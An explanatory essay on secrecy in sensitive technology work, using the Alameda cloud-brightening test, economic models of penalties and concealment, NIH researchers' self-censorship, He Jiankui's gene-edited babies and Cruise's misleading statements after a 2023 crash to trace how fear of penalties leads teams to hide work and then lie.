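# Secrecy in sensitive technology work: its effects on honesty, oversight and shared beliefs

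## What is a secret, and how does it differ from privacy and from a lie?

Secrecy in sensitive technology work means that a team building or studying dangerous or controversial technology deliberately keeps information from people who would want it or have a claim to it. States have always kept military secrets, but Peter Galison, a historian of science, says the kind of knowledge they try to protect changed with the Second World War, in the panel discussion *What We Have Learned about Limiting Knowledge in a Democracy* (Galison, Navasky and colleagues, 2010). The secrecy laws of the First World War mostly protected single facts, such as the position of a ship. With nuclear physics, microwave physics and rocketry, governments began trying to hold back whole fields of knowledge. Civilian teams now face similar choices in gene editing, climate engineering and advanced AI. They may also hide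 their work because they expect their own public, funders or government to stop it or punish the people doing it.

A climate experiment from 2024 is an example. On 2 April, a team led by the University of Washington began spraying a mist of sea-salt particles from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. The team was studying marine cloud brightening, which aims to cool the planet by making clouds over the ocean reflect more sunlight. The organisers kept the details quiet because they worried that critics would try to stop them, according to Flavelle's New York Times report on the test, *Warming is Getting Worse*. Scientific American's *Geoengineering Test Quietly Launches Salt Crystals into Atmosphere* gives a similar motive, that they wanted to avoid public backlash. Alameda's mayor learned of the experiment from the Times. The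 city stopped it in May, and in June the council voted unanimously against letting it resume.

A year later, a reporter obtained more than 400 internal documents. Hiar (2025), in *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show*, reports that they show the team was already planning a test over 3,900 square miles of ocean before the Alameda test began. The university rejects the charge of secrecy, pointing out that team members had raised the possibility of open-ocean tests in scientific papers.

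The Alameda case suggests a sequence that secretive technical work in general might follow. Teams that expect penalties hide what they do. Hiding leads them to lie, leaves people with different beliefs because only some know about the work, and eventually causes accidents. It also weakens external oversight, meaning scrutiny by outsiders who can learn what an organisation does and act on it, such as regulators, legislators, auditors and the press. Any of these steps can fail to follow. A team that fears punishment might drop the project, and a team that hides its project might never lie. Reporters on Alameda found concealment and a motive for it but no accident, so the case is evidence only about the early part of the sequence.

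### Secrecy, privacy and confidentiality

The philosopher Sissela Bok wrote in 1983 that keeping a secret from someone means deliberately preventing them from getting the information or any evidence of it. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele similarly defined a secret in 1988 as information that one party intentionally withholds from another. Mahon, in *Secrets vs. Lies*, objects that both definitions include ordinary reticence. A passenger who doesn't tell the stranger beside her on a plane about her inoperable tumour withholds information on purpose, but nobody would accuse her of keeping a secret. If she doesn't tell her son, the accusation may be fair. Mahon attributes the difference to relevance. A speaker keeps a secret when she believes something, believes that her listener doesn't believe it, believes that it matters to the purpose of their conversation, and leaves it unsaid.

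Mahon restricts his account to conversations, so it fits badly with a city that never hears of an experiment. The broader definition at the start of this section works better for organisations. It is deliberately broad enough to include both a trade recipe and a concealed hazard, and calling either one a secret leaves open whether anybody should keep it.

People confuse privacy with secrecy because both involve control over information. Dentith (2023), in *Secrets and Privacy*, distinguishes them by subject and effort. Privacy concerns personal matters, while a secret can concern anything. A person can often keep a matter private just by not mentioning it, whereas a secret needs active concealment. This contrast in effort is loose, since people also take active steps to protect their privacy, such as locking a diary. The same fact can be private at one time and secret at another. For example,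 someone may regard their gender identity as nobody else's business and later, under an oppressive regime, have to hide it from the authorities.

For technical teams, what the information is about matters more than the effort made to conceal it. A hospital protects its patients' privacy when it locks up their records, but its rate of surgical errors isn't personal to anyone. Dentith mentions the concern that governments and businesses use claims of privacy to act secretively. A useful check on such a claim is to ask whose personal life the information describes.

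Confidentiality begins when people share a secret and someone takes on a duty to guard it. Bok, quoted in Lee's *Bok on Confidentiality*, defined it as the boundaries around shared secrets and the process of guarding them. An engineer who signs a non-disclosure agreement owes her employer silence, but the agreement doesn't establish that the employer ought to be keeping the secret.

### Lies, and the ground between silence and lying

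The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, under which a person lies when she makes a statement to someone else that she believes is false, and intends that person to believe it. Silence is therefore not a lie, unless people have agreed beforehand that it will stand for a particular answer.

A true statement isn't a lie either, even when the speaker uses it to mislead. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. Some writers do count such statements as lies. Bok, for example, defined a lie as any intentionally deceptive message that a person states, which includes Mary's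 answer.

An organisation with a secret can respond to a reporter's questions by saying nothing, paltering (misleading with true statements) or lying. A cover story, a false or misleading account that protects a secret, may use paltering or lies. The Alameda records contain an example of withholding, the mildest of the three responses. Before a National Public Radio reporter visited in November 2023, a communications strategist told the team that there would be "no mention" of the Alameda study. The researchers apparently mentioned it anyway. NPR later told Hiar's publication that they did discuss the study with its reporter, who covered it five months after the visit.

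### Whether a secret needs a justification

Bok held that lying and secrecy differ morally from the outset. "Whereas every lie stands in need of justification," she wrote, "all secrets do not," meaning that some secrets need no defence. Her reason is that people need some control over secrecy to run their own lives. In a passage that Lee quotes in *Bok*, she ties this control to identity, plans, action and property, and says that without any of it human beings could not remain "either sane or free".

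Mahon agrees that lying is worse than keeping a secret, but he thinks the difference is one of degree, so keeping a secret also needs a justification, though a weaker one. Suppose two friends at a conference are deciding how to spend a free afternoon, and one doesn't mention a new gallery that she knows the other would enjoy. She would want to be told if their positions were reversed. By keeping quiet, she treats her friend as less deserving of the information than herself, simply because she is herself. Mahon adapts this reasoning from Kant's argument against lying, although Kant himself defended keeping secrets.

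Surprise parties, secret ballots and anonymous peer review seem innocent, which is an obvious objection to the claim that secrecy needs justifying. Mahon answers that each has a good justification, and that a justification can be needed even when it is easy to find. This answer can't settle the matter, because Bok could just as well say that the ease of finding one shows how weak the presumption against secrecy is. The argument from reversed positions is more persuasive, though it has more force in some relationships than in others. Rival firms don't expect to see each other's designs, so neither has much of a complaint when the other withholds them. But researchers who live next door to someone else's outdoor experiment would want to know about it.

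That gives even a reader who sides with Bok a reason to ask for a justification when a team hides its work from people it may put at risk. Another reason is that Bok's grounds are mostly about individual people and only partly apply to a laboratory, which has plans and property to protect but no sanity.

Don Fallis goes further than Mahon, arguing that leaving someone ignorant may be as bad as deceiving them, since both manipulate what a person believes and hence what they do. Mahon objects that Fallis then can't distinguish the passenger who is reticent with a stranger from the parent who hides a tumour from her children.

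### Shallow and deep secrets

People can know that someone is keeping a secret from them without knowing what it is. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) takes up Scheppele's example of an employee whose boss held a closed-door meeting about her performance last week. What was said there is a shallow secret if she knows the meeting took place, and a deep secret if she doesn't. She can ask about a shallow secret, complain or start looking, but she can't do this with a deep secret because she doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

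Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out that it is difficult to request information under freedom-of-information law if you don't know it exists.

Pozen, a legal scholar writing about government, treats the depth of a secret as a continuum. A secret's depth depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. The sort of people can matter more than the number. In his example, the CIA is plotting to assassinate a foreign prime minister, and only intelligence officers and a few White House officials know. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers, whose main job is to enforce the law, are also told, the plot may not survive, even though the public still knows nothing.

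He also describes what he calls the problem of specification. If secrets are described generally enough, hardly any are deep, because every employee knows that her boss will assess her at some point. The quarrel over Alameda is an example. The university says that the papers had mentioned open-ocean testing in general, while the city complained about one machine on one ship, and both can be right. The test was a deep secret to the mayor until she read the newspaper, but the team's donors and its colleagues in two federal agencies had been hearing about it for months.

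Pozen concludes that deep secrets are much harder to justify than shallow ones. Shallow secrets aren't necessarily safe, though. Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall, points to shallow secrets that conceal illegal government conduct, where the public knows that officials are withholding something but can't access it.

### Secrets inside an organisation

Compartmentalisation means dividing information inside an organisation so that each person knows only what their task requires. A machinist who cuts a metal part to a drawing, without learning what device it is for, works in a compartment. The arrangement is deliberate and limits what any one employee can leak.

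Structural secrecy can look similar to the machinist, but nobody designed it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term for the way an organisation's division of labour and rules hide problems without anyone intending it. Suppose one office logs a worn seal and another logs a drop in pressure, and no procedure brings the two reports together. Vaughan developed the idea while studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The Field Guide summarises her account as one in which engineers did raise concerns, but the relevant information never came together in one place. Structural secrecy isn't secrecy by the definition at the start of this section, because nobody means to withhold anything. The distinction matters both for assigning blame after an accident and for choosing remedies, since protecting people who speak up won't help much if nobody sees their reports together.

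### What a team hides, and from whom

Teams often speak of "the secret" as if it were one thing, when they may be hiding any of four.

The technical content is how the thing works or how to make it. The case for secrecy is strongest here, because some true information is dangerous to spread, a danger Nick Bostrom calls an information hazard. Galison would not want instructions for making binary chemical weapons on the web. But he argues that citizens can usually debate such weapons without knowing how to make them. They need to know that nuclear weapons exist and roughly what they do, but not what percentage of the X-rays a beryllium coating reflects.

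A team can also hide a project's existence, as the American government does with its classified "black" programmes. It can hide the risks, too. In August 2023, before a meeting with officials of the Hornet museum, someone on the Alameda team wrote that they were seeking help with an air-quality review but that "I'd avoid scaring them overly". The message concerned the museum's officials, not the general public, and is better evidence of a wish to limit alarm than of a hidden hazard. Finally, a team can hide how it makes decisions: who pays, who can call a halt, and what comes next if a test succeeds. SilverLining, the advocacy group that worked with the university on Alameda, does not publish a full list of its donors.

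A company can keep a design secret while still announcing the project, publishing its risks and naming the people in charge. If a team withholds technical content because it is dangerous, it needs a further argument for hiding its decisions as well.

Whom a secret is kept from matters as much as what it contains. Most people who defend secrecy are thinking of rivals, whether competing firms or hostile states. *Secrecy at Work*, a book about ordinary organisations, treats protecting knowledge from competitors as one of secrecy's obvious functions. The public, regulators and colleagues have different claims to the information, but a rule written to keep it from rivals can shut them all out too.

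The historian Naomi Oreskes described such a rule on the same panel as Galison. The US Navy classified the locations of seamounts, underwater mountains of some military significance, and the secrecy covered the whole programme. Critics warned in the 1960s that other people in the Navy couldn't use the data because they wouldn't know it existed. The Navy rejected the argument. A submarine later ran into a seamount, with loss of life. Oreskes sees this as the warning coming true, although her brief account doesn't establish that the classification caused the collision.

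Secrecy rules can keep information from some people while letting others see it. Galison notes that judges routinely handle trade secrets and other sensitive evidence by reading documents in private or appointing a technical expert. In his account, the Supreme Court gave up that option in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953, when it let the Air Force withhold an accident report that the justices had not read. The court could have examined the report without revealing it to foreign governments.

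### What counts as a penalty

The first link in the chain depends on which penalties teams fear. These include legal sanctions, lawsuits, lost funding, public attack and damage to careers, so they need not come from a court or regulator. Fear of a penalty can affect what a team does even if the penalty never happens.

Solar geoengineering, the wider field to which cloud brightening belongs, has met several of these. Alameda's council banned the test. Florida passed a law in 2025 against releasing substances into the air to affect the temperature, weather or sunlight, and a member of Congress introduced a bill to criminalise the technology after wrongly suggesting that it had caused a deadly flood in Texas. Those measures came after the Alameda test, so they can't explain why the team kept quiet in 2024, though the next team may take them into account. The programme's prospects of federal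 support also shrank. In June 2024 its director wrote to colleagues that access to government aircraft "isn't going to happen any time soon". The city also accused the organisers of breaching the museum's lease, an accusation that can lead to a lawsuit. Career damage is harder to observe from outside, because hiring committees rarely explain why they chose a less controversial candidate.

A penalty for hiding work is also easy to confuse with a penalty for doing it. The University of Washington's *Cloud Brightening Study in California Is Halted by Local Officials* records that Alameda's officials objected that nobody had told them about the test, and that the city also cited possible health concerns. Telling the council earlier might have saved the experiment if it was reacting mainly to the secrecy. But if the council objected mainly to the spraying, telling it earlier would only have brought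 the ban forward, and the organisers' fear was well founded.

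## Why do penalties make teams hide controversial work instead of stopping it?

A team that expects punishment for its work can stop, carry on in the open, or carry on while making itself harder to catch. Economists analysed the first two choices well before the third. Gary Becker's 1968 essay on crime and punishment treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A fine of 100 with a one-in-ten chance of detection then deters as well as a fine of 1,000 with a one-in-a-hundred chance, at least for someone indifferent to risk. Since raising a fine costs the government nothing, a government that wants to save money should raise it as far as it can and employ fewer inspectors.

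Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added the third choice by letting offenders reduce the chance that the authorities will catch and fine them. Those efforts use up resources, so the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. Parker (2007), in *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties*, calls such costs obvious for organisations. A company might pay for lawyers, separate premises and non-disclosure agreements. Individuals bear subtler costs when they give up productive opportunities. For example, a researcher might stay away from conferences so that nobody asks what she is working on.

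### A bigger fine and a better hiding place

An illustration with invented numbers shows how this works. A team spends an amount e on hiding. Its chance of detection is 0.5·exp(−0.1e), so it faces even odds if it spends nothing, and each extra unit of spending cuts the remaining chance by about a tenth. If the authorities find the project, the team pays a fine F. It wants to make the sum of its hiding costs and its expected fine as small as possible:

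e + 0.5·exp(−0.1e)·F

The team should keep spending until one more unit of hiding saves exactly one unit of expected fine. That happens at e = 10·ln(F/20).

| Fine | Spending on hiding | Chance of detection | Expected fine | Total cost | Total cost if hiding were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.1 | 10% | 10 | 26.1 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 39.1 | 1% | 10 | 49.1 | 500 |

Multiplying the fine by ten leaves the expected fine unchanged, because the team hides well enough to cancel the increase. Teams whose projects are worth between 26.1 and 49.1 to them now give up, since the total cost exceeds the gain. But every project worth more than 49.1 still goes ahead, and the authorities' chance of finding it falls from 10% to 1%. If the projects that teams value most are also the most dangerous, the higher fine stops some less dangerous projects but makes the most dangerous ones harder to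 find.

The expected fines tie at exactly 10 because the example uses an exponential formula. With a different formula, the expected fine could rise or fall. More generally, a bigger fine makes hiding more worthwhile. Fines below 20 don't lead to any hiding in this example, because risking the fine is cheaper than hiding.

Making concealment less effective works better than raising the fine. Suppose each unit spent on hiding is half as effective, so that 0.05 replaces 0.1 in the formula. At a fine of 100, the team spends 18.3 on hiding, faces a 20% chance of detection and bears a total cost of 38.3. More teams stop the work than before, and those that continue are easier to detect. A public register of trials or legal protection for employees who disclose the work might have this effect.

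### When knowing is what gets punished

A team may avoid looking for hazards, so that it has no findings to conceal, if discovering a risk creates a duty to publish it or supplies evidence for a future lawsuit. General Motors took a similar precaution by giving staff a list of words to avoid when writing about defects, which kept damaging phrases out of the files.

In the model in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985), testing is free, and a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers know that a silent seller could have tested, so they take silence as bad news, and the seller does better to test and publish. Under a disclosure law, any seller who had tested would have had to publish, so buyers infer that a silent seller doesn't know the product's quality, and they assume it is average rather than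 bad.

Testing usually costs something, though the amount varies by firm, and *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) builds its model around this. Consumers can't tell whether a silent firm has bad results or no results, so silence hurts its sales only moderately. A firm that may stay silent can therefore test, advertise a good result and hide a bad one. If it must publish everything, it gains less from testing because it can no longer hide bad results.

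Another invented example illustrates the size of the effect. A hundred customers value a product at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the product costs nothing to make. It is equally likely to be harmless or to harm each buyer by 80. If customers expect harm h, the most the firm can earn is (100 − h)²/4. It earns 2,500 if customers know the product is safe, 100 if they know it is dangerous, and 900 if nobody has tested it and they expect harm of 40.

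- With mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns 1,300 on average, against 900 for staying ignorant. The test is worth 400 to it.
- With voluntary disclosure, suppose two-fifths of firms test and those with bad results keep quiet. Customers then expect harm of 50 from any silent firm, which earns 625. A firm that tests earns either 2,500 or 625, about 1,563 on average, so the test is worth about 938.

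Any firm whose test costs between 400 and 938 will test under the voluntary rule but not under the mandatory one.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. The case for voluntary disclosure is that firms test more, so more of them discover and announce that their products are safe, though they keep bad results to themselves. Outsiders watching a dangerous technology mostly need the bad results, so this is a weak argument for letting laboratories keep quiet and a better one for requiring tests as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell say that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should require firms to disclose what they find. In practice, regulators know too little to regulate testing well. For example, American rules make manufacturers test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and test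 how a mattress resists flame but not whether its smoke is toxic.

The effect of a duty to disclose also depends on the form of liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product does, however careful it was. Customers who know they will receive full compensation don't need to worry about the risk, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it was careless. Firms in the model take enough care to escape liability, so customers go uncompensated, as they would without it, and a duty to disclose again discourages testing. Full compensation is hard to imagine for the worst accidents in biology or AI, where the harm could exceed a firm's total assets.

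Two disputes from 2025 concern whether technology companies have responded this way. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), leaked internal documents that included the company's research on how Instagram affected teenagers, and journalists and legislators used the research against the company. In September 2025, former Meta researchers told a United States Senate subcommittee that after the leak, company lawyers began to screen, and sometimes block, research on the safety of children using its virtual-reality products. Meta rejected this account as a false picture built from selected documents, and pointed to youth-safety studies it had approved since the leak.

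If the researchers are right, Meta reacted to punishment by learning less. But privacy law could also explain some of what they described, because it restricts the information a company may collect about young children, and lawyers would screen such studies even if nobody had leaked anything. The number of studies Meta approved doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves out the studies that lawyers turned down and the questions they removed. A comparison of what researchers proposed before and after 2021, with the lawyers' reasons for their decisions, would be much better evidence.

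Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research that reflected badly on AI, such as findings about lost jobs, and that an economist who left had complained internally of a tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy. OpenAI said that it had expanded its economic research, and that a company building the technology should work on solutions as well as publish on difficult subjects. Fear of a hostile public or government could lead a company to hold back such findings, but so could an ordinary wish to sell its product, so the episode is weak evidence about the effect of penalties.

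### Rewording the work or dropping it

Few figures show how many people disguise controversial work and how many abandon it. Some come from American health researchers whom politicians attacked in 2003. That July, Representative Patrick Toomey proposed defunding five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Four of them concerned sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes. In October, several members of Congress questioned the NIH's director about ten grants, and the next day a committee staffer mistakenly sent the agency a list of more than 250 grants belonging to 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobby, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed every grant, defended them all and withdrew no money.

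For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers affected by the two episodes, then sent a survey to all 162, of whom 82 replied. About half (51%) said they now removed "red flag" words, including "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange", from the titles and abstracts of their NIH applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Seventeen percent had dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and 7% had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people in sexual minorities. (The abstract says that a quarter eliminated entire topics, apparently by adding these two groups together.) Four respondents changed careers, including one who left academic research.

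So three times as many researchers disguised their work as dropped any of it. The avoidance model would predict this when hiding is easy, and editing an abstract takes an afternoon, while losing a grant can set a researcher back years. NIH project officers often recommended the rewording, so the funder knew what it was paying for. The researchers were hiding from congressional staff and activists, who they assumed had found them by searching the agency's public database of grants for keywords. The rewording also made the database less useful to everyone else. Kempner could not use it to check whether funding for research on sexuality had fallen, because the researchers had taken out the words she would have searched for.

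All this happened even though no researcher lost a grant. Most of the respondents had applied to the NIH again, and only about a third thought the controversy had hurt their own chances, even though over half thought the agency had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour. Kempner's explanation is that they censored themselves to keep getting funded. A tenth of the respondents were proud to find their names on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger, but even researchers who said the attack had strengthened their commitment still censored themselves.

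Applicants always shape their proposals to please funders, so rewording alone would prove little. Kempner therefore counted only changes that researchers blamed on the controversy. Her findings depend on what people remembered two or three years later, and she says the study cannot demonstrate causation. The people who replied may also not be typical. Of those she approached, three declined because they feared someone might subpoena the data, and eight were plainly enthusiastic.

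### Secrecy with an end date

A fine harms a team whenever it is imposed, but a ban on an experiment does harm mostly if it comes before the experiment is over. A team that fears a ban may therefore need secrecy only until then. The climate researchers in Alameda and the Chinese scientist who produced the first gene-edited babies both planned to make their work public at a time they chose.

In Alameda, the organisers gave The New York Times and a local newspaper exclusive access to what they presented as the first firing of the sprayer on 2 April 2024. The university had released a description of the study the day before, and the team had filed a weather-modification form with federal regulators, as Scientific American reported. Visitors to the museum could watch. But Sarah Doherty, who directs the university's programme, told the city council in June that the team had already sprayed on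 26, 27 and 28 March, according to Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*. Each spray lasted less than three minutes.

The Alameda team had seen what could happen to such experiments. Harvard University's SCoPEx project had planned to release reflective particles in the stratosphere over northern Sweden. Harvard cancelled a test flight in 2021 after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, and it ended the project in March 2024. One of the lead investigators concluded from the Swedish cancellation that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". Louise Bedsworth, who served on the project's advisory committee, quotes him with alarm in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*. The Alameda team had told its donors in 2021 that "public perception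 challenges" remained a risk.

Doherty has since explained the motive herself, saying in SRM360's *New Details Emerge on Cancelled Outdoor SRM Experiment in Alameda* (2025) that because of the controversy around the research, "we took too cautious an approach" and waited too long to inform the public. People in charge rarely say this so plainly, and her account agrees with what the Times reported at the launch.

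Other explanations fit the evidence less well. The team had shared its plan with colleagues at two federal agencies, so competition with other scientists is an unlikely motive. The record also doesn't suggest that the team was concealing a known danger, since experts the city hired found "little to no risk in the community or to wildlife". A mistake could explain why nobody applied to the city. Doherty told the council that the researchers believed they had met the regional permit rules and had wrongly assumed that the museum's arrangement with the city covered the tests. But a mistake doesn't explain the strategist's instruction, months earlier, to keep the study out of a conversation with a reporter.

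It is harder to say whether openness would have led to a ban, as the team expected. Besides the lack of notice and the possible effects on health, City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024) lists two concerns: the researchers had not approached the regional air and water regulators, and they were spraying close to the public, especially young people. Earlier consultation would have dealt with the first concern, but the second only if the team had moved the sprayer. Councilmember Malia Vella objected even to considering the request, because "we're rewarding the fact that there was no disclosure".

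SCoPEx doesn't prove that openness gets experiments cancelled either. Bedsworth says Harvard set up her committee several years after the project began, and outsiders saw it as an afterthought. Shaun Fitzgerald, who directs the Centre for Climate Repair at Cambridge, contrasts both failures with cloud brightening over the Great Barrier Reef and ice thickening in northern Canada, where researchers involved local people and the work went ahead. His centre coordinates such research, so he has an interest in showing that it can win consent. People living beside a threatened reef may also be more willing to consent. David Keith, who helped lead the Harvard project, thinks the demand for agreement goes too far, because nobody would research controversial subjects if they all needed a broad consensus first.

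At one point in the records, pressure nearly led the team to conceal more. Hiar reports that on 15 May 2024, after the experiment had been halted, someone on the team suggested that SilverLining pay to keep the museum closed during the tests, "to give us some breathing space". Someone else replied that the community might find that even worse.

Hiar's records also include a research plan from 2023 that made the 3,900-square-mile ocean test conditional on success in Alameda. Doherty "categorically" denies that the team was working towards such a test. She says the reporting conflates theoretical descriptions of possible studies with unrelated meetings about ordinary observations of the atmosphere. The plan priced the two experiments together at $10 million to $20 million, and the team submitted it as part of a funding request. It was therefore more than an academic exercise, but the request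 doesn't show that the team had decided to go ahead. If the team did hope to run the ocean test, losing the Alameda experiment would have put that test at risk too, which gave the team more reason to avoid a fight.

The gene-editing case involves a much more serious deception. In June 2017, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, began enrolling couples in a trial that would use CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA, on human embryos to disable a gene that HIV uses to infect cells. Twin girls were born in October 2018. He planned to announce the births a month or two after an international summit on genome editing that November, with a published paper and an exclusive Associated Press story. But he had posted descriptions of the trial in an official Chinese registry without telling his publicist, Ryan Ferrell. The plan collapsed when a reporter for MIT Technology Review found them.

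According to Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019), Ferrell later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what He was doing. They included a Nobel laureate, business executives and at least one Chinese politician. Bill Efcavitch, an adviser to He's sequencing company, asked him why he would risk his career this way, and thought the world was much more likely to demonise him than to celebrate him. William Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Stanford, said that He "did not do this in a corner" (Associated Press, 2019), and had tried to talk him out of it.

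A desire for fame doesn't fully explain He's secrecy. Chinese investigators said he had pursued personal fame, as China Daily reported, and Steve Lombardi, a consultant who was arranging meetings with investors for him, guessed that he wanted to make a splash. Scientists who want to be first often hide their work from competitors until they publish, which could explain why He delayed his announcement, but not why he deceived a hospital ethics committee. The court that convicted him found that he had used forged papers to win ethical approval and had misled the doctors, who implanted the embryos without knowing they had been edited, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*. A scientist who expected approval would have had no reason to do either.

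He Jiankui's choice of confidants fits this too. He told advisers and people who might find him investors, and deceived the people whose refusal would have stopped him. The case calls for some caution because the early official inquiry included no outsiders and published no proof of its charges, and Science reported in 2019 that He had not publicly admitted any wrongdoing. If the court's findings are right, the case involved plain wrongdoing as well as fear of refusal, so it is weak evidence of how a scientist with a lawful but unpopular project would behave.

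A penalty for knowing about the work may have helped keep He's confidants silent. When He emailed news of the pregnancy to Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, Mello objected that he was endangering the child's health and added, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this." Mello stayed on as an adviser to He's company (Choi and Marchione, 2019, *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*). Yu Jun, a Chinese geneticist who was in the room while He explained the trial to two couples, says that he was chatting with someone else and that it was none of his business. Stephen Quake, He's former supervisor at Stanford, says he advised against the experiment and later urged He to get the proper approvals.

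Scientists can stay silent even when they don't fear punishment. According to Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, some of those who knew said they had been unsure what He Jiankui intended, and scientists were still debating afterwards how anyone should raise an alarm. The investigations that followed made it look risky to have known. Stanford investigated three faculty members over their dealings with He, and cleared them. Rice University investigated Michael Deem, He's doctoral adviser, who later left. According to Williams, in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, Deem denies through his lawyers a report that he regularly received data from the trial. Universities have good reason to investigate people who may have helped, but the next scientist who receives such an email may decide it is safest not to open the attachment. Hurlbut thinks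 everybody would do better to admit openly what they knew and did.

### When penalties simply deter

Penalties do stop some work. In the avoidance model, a team drops a project when it is worth less to them than the cost of hiding it plus the expected fine, and the 17% of Kempner's respondents who dropped studies may have made roughly that calculation. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Perlis and Merz, 2005), an earlier study, gives examples from other fields. It drew on 10 pilot interviews and 41 longer ones with researchers at leading American departments in seven fields, according to Bioethics Today's *What Scientists Will Not Touch?*. Half felt constrained by formal limits such as funding bans, and even more by informal or unspoken rules, CBS News reported. Several, including one who said "I would like to lunatic-proof my life as much as possible," avoided studying dogs or other higher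 mammals because they feared animal-rights activists.

Those scientists had an easy alternative, since many questions in biology don't require dogs. A researcher who can easily switch to a related subject will often do so, while one whose career depends on the controversial subject has more reason to disguise it. How hard the work is to conceal also matters. A sprayer on the deck of a museum ship is easy to see once a city starts looking, and the team stopped spraying when the city told it to, according to City of Alameda's *City responds to questions*. By June, SilverLining's director was writing about making another proposal to the city, after more local support and education. A year later, the mayor told Hiar that she knew of no further outreach.

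Academic scientists can also hide their work for only so long. They are rewarded mostly for publishing, so a result that stays secret forever is nearly worthless to them, and both He and the Alameda team wanted an audience eventually. A company can sell a product for years without publishing its internal research, so it has less reason to plan an end to its secrecy.

Nobody can tell from cases like these how often penalties deter controversial work and how often they lead teams to hide it. Reporters write about concealment that failed, while successful concealment and quietly abandoned projects go unreported. Jon Merz, who co-wrote the 2005 study, made this point about his own interviews, saying, "We don't know really what's not being done."

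The avoidance model suggests that the target of a penalty matters as much as its size. Suppose the team in the first illustration could declare its project, at a cost of 35 in delays and lost support. With a fine of 100, hiding costs only 26.1, so the team hides. If the authorities raise the fine to 1,000 only for undeclared projects, similar to the leniency some regulators offer for self-reporting, hiding costs 49.1 and the team declares the project. But if declaring the project is likely to get it banned, the cost of declaring is the project's whole value, and the team will still hide a project worth more than 49.1.

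## How does keeping a secret lead to lying?

A team that hides its work still has to deal with people who ask about it. Suppose a seed company is growing genetically modified wheat in a rented field and hasn't told the neighbours. At first the company only has to say nothing. Then a neighbour asks what is in the field, and the manager replies that the company rents several fields in the county, which is true but isn't an answer. The neighbour says he's glad it is ordinary wheat, and the manager doesn't correct him. As more people ask, the company tells its staff to say it is testing irrigation equipment. Finally the agriculture department asks on a form whether the company grows modified crops, and somebody ticks "no".

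The manager evades the first question because refusing to answer would suggest that there was something to hide. She lets the neighbour's wrong guess stand because correcting it would reveal as much as answering him. Once several employees are answering questions, their evasions may not match, and a cover story gives them all the same thing to say. By the time the form arrives, a truthful answer would expose the cover story as well as the wheat. Telling the truth becomes riskier for the company at each step, because it could now be punished for the earlier deception too.

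By the traditional definition of lying, the company doesn't lie until it tells the cover story. Bok thought that every lie needs a justification but that not every secret does. Because she counted misleading truths as lies, she would ask the company for a justification as soon as it used true statements to mislead.

Real teams skip steps or stop partway. The Alameda researchers first planned not to mention their study, then presented their fourth day of spraying as the first. He Jiankui, by contrast, went straight to using forged papers, according to the court that convicted him. He needed a hospital committee's approval, which he could not get by staying silent.

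### Cruise's accident of 2 October 2023

At about half past nine that evening in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman at a crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The other driver fled. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told the authorities. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors for a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator.

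Early news stories blamed the taxi alone, partly because the fire department's statement left out the other car. Cruise was trying to expand in the city, and one executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Cruise had a 14-second video showing that the other car had hit the woman first, so its staff began correcting the story. At 12:16 a.m. the communications team drafted a line for reporters saying that the taxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", not yet knowing that this was wrong.

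At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted in an internal channel with 77 members that the taxi had driven on after first stopping. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed. At 6:45 the senior leaders considered changing the company's public statement and decided against it. One participant explained to the investigators that "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". Into the afternoon, communications staff kept telling reporters that the taxi had come to a complete stop, and showed them a clip that ended at the moment of impact. The company's account began as an honest mistake and became a falsehood in about six hours, although no one had made up anything new.

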